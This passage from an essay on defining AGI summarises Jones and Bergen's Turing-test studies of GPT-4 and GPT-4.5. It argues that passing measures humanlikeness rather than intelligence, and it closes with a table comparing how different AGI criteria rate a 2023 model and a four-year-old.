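The Turing test doesn't need a list of abilities or weights, because the interrogator can ask about anything. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run it several times. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the Nature comment.) For their first study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they put the game on a public website. Each interrogator chatted by text for up to five minutes with one partner, either a person or a program, and then said which it was. They analysed 4,730 games.

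GPT-4's results depended heavily on the prompt. Interrogators took it for a person in 49.7% of games with the best prompt and 6% with the worst, though the worst was used in only 18 games. The best prompt told GPT-4 to act young and a bit sassy, spell badly, and admit that it was bad at maths and didn't know much. Interrogators correctly judged people to be human 66% of the time. They took ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for a person 22% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-3.5 with its best prompt.

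*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a later, more controlled study with 500 paid participants. It again used one partner at a time and a version of the best prompt. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, real people 67% and ELIZA 22%. They were not statistically better than chance at recognising GPT-4 as a machine, so GPT-4 passed this version of the test, although real people were still significantly more convincing. GPT-4 also beat Turing's forecast that by the end of the twentieth century a machine would fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes.

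Turing had imagined a harder game, in which the interrogator questions a person and a machine side by side. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 284 participants. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, a later model, over the actual person as the human 73% of the time. The Nature comment's Turing-test evidence comes from this result. The result depended on a prompt that told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture and used slang. Without that character, interrogators picked it 36% of the time.

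The original GPT-4 was not in this experiment. GPT-4o, which was given no character to play, won 21% of the time, about the same as ELIZA. Jones and Bergen mention earlier side-by-side tests in which people identified older language models more than 90% of the time. So the evidence that a 2023 system could pass comes from the easier game.

A pass in these studies is weak evidence of intelligence, because most interrogators did not try to test for it. In the 2024 study, 36% made small talk, while only 13% asked about knowledge or reasoning. Those who asked about logic or mathematics identified their partner correctly 78% of the time. Interrogators most often cited style, such as spelling and tone, as the reason for their verdict. GPT-3.5 was judged human 50% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4, although it did far worse on many false-belief tasks. In the 2025 study, some of the most accurate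 verdicts came from interrogators who judged a partner human for not knowing something, because they expected a machine to know it. A model can therefore do better if its answers show less knowledge.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system seems, which takes more than intelligence. They reject the idea that simple tricks alone explain the result, since GPT-4.5 had to seem more human than a real person in each game. That is fair, and keeping up a character through an unpredictable conversation is a real skill. But a five-minute chat cannot show whether a system could learn a new game or remember the conversation the next day. Morris and colleagues similarly say that the test is not enough to identify AGI, because modern language models already pass some versions of it.

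A four-year-old could not take the test, because she cannot read or type. If an adult typed her answers, many interrogators would probably recognise a child from how she talks, not from how well she thinks. She would also be easier for a machine to imitate than an educated adult would be, because the machine would have less to get right.

### The verdicts side by side

The table adds four criteria from earlier in the debate. Chen and colleagues say outright that children have general intelligence. The other verdicts on the child are inferences from the rules.

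| Criterion | GPT-4 or a similar 2023 model | A four-year-old | What drives the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth, as in the Noema essay | General | General in taking on new tasks, but with a much smaller range | How much weight knowledge gets |
| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI | Would not qualify | None: both fall short of working adults |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Emerging AGI, the lowest general level | The same level or below it | Whether "an unskilled human" can be a child |
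| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 27% | Far below 100%, with points for different abilities | Reading and mathematics help the model; memory and perception help the child |
| Stricter average (Fourati) | 7% | Probably low | Each has abilities close to zero, but not the same ones |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No verdict | No verdict | Nobody can calculate either score |
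| Turing test | Passes the one-partner version with a suitable prompt | Cannot take it unaided | Typing and conversational style |
| Chollet's definition | Probably low, with no exact score | Probably higher, with no exact score | How much experience lies behind each new skill |
| The Nature comment's tiers | Most of the lowest tier and parts of the next | Generally intelligent, but fails the lowest tier | The tiers are evidence, not requirements |
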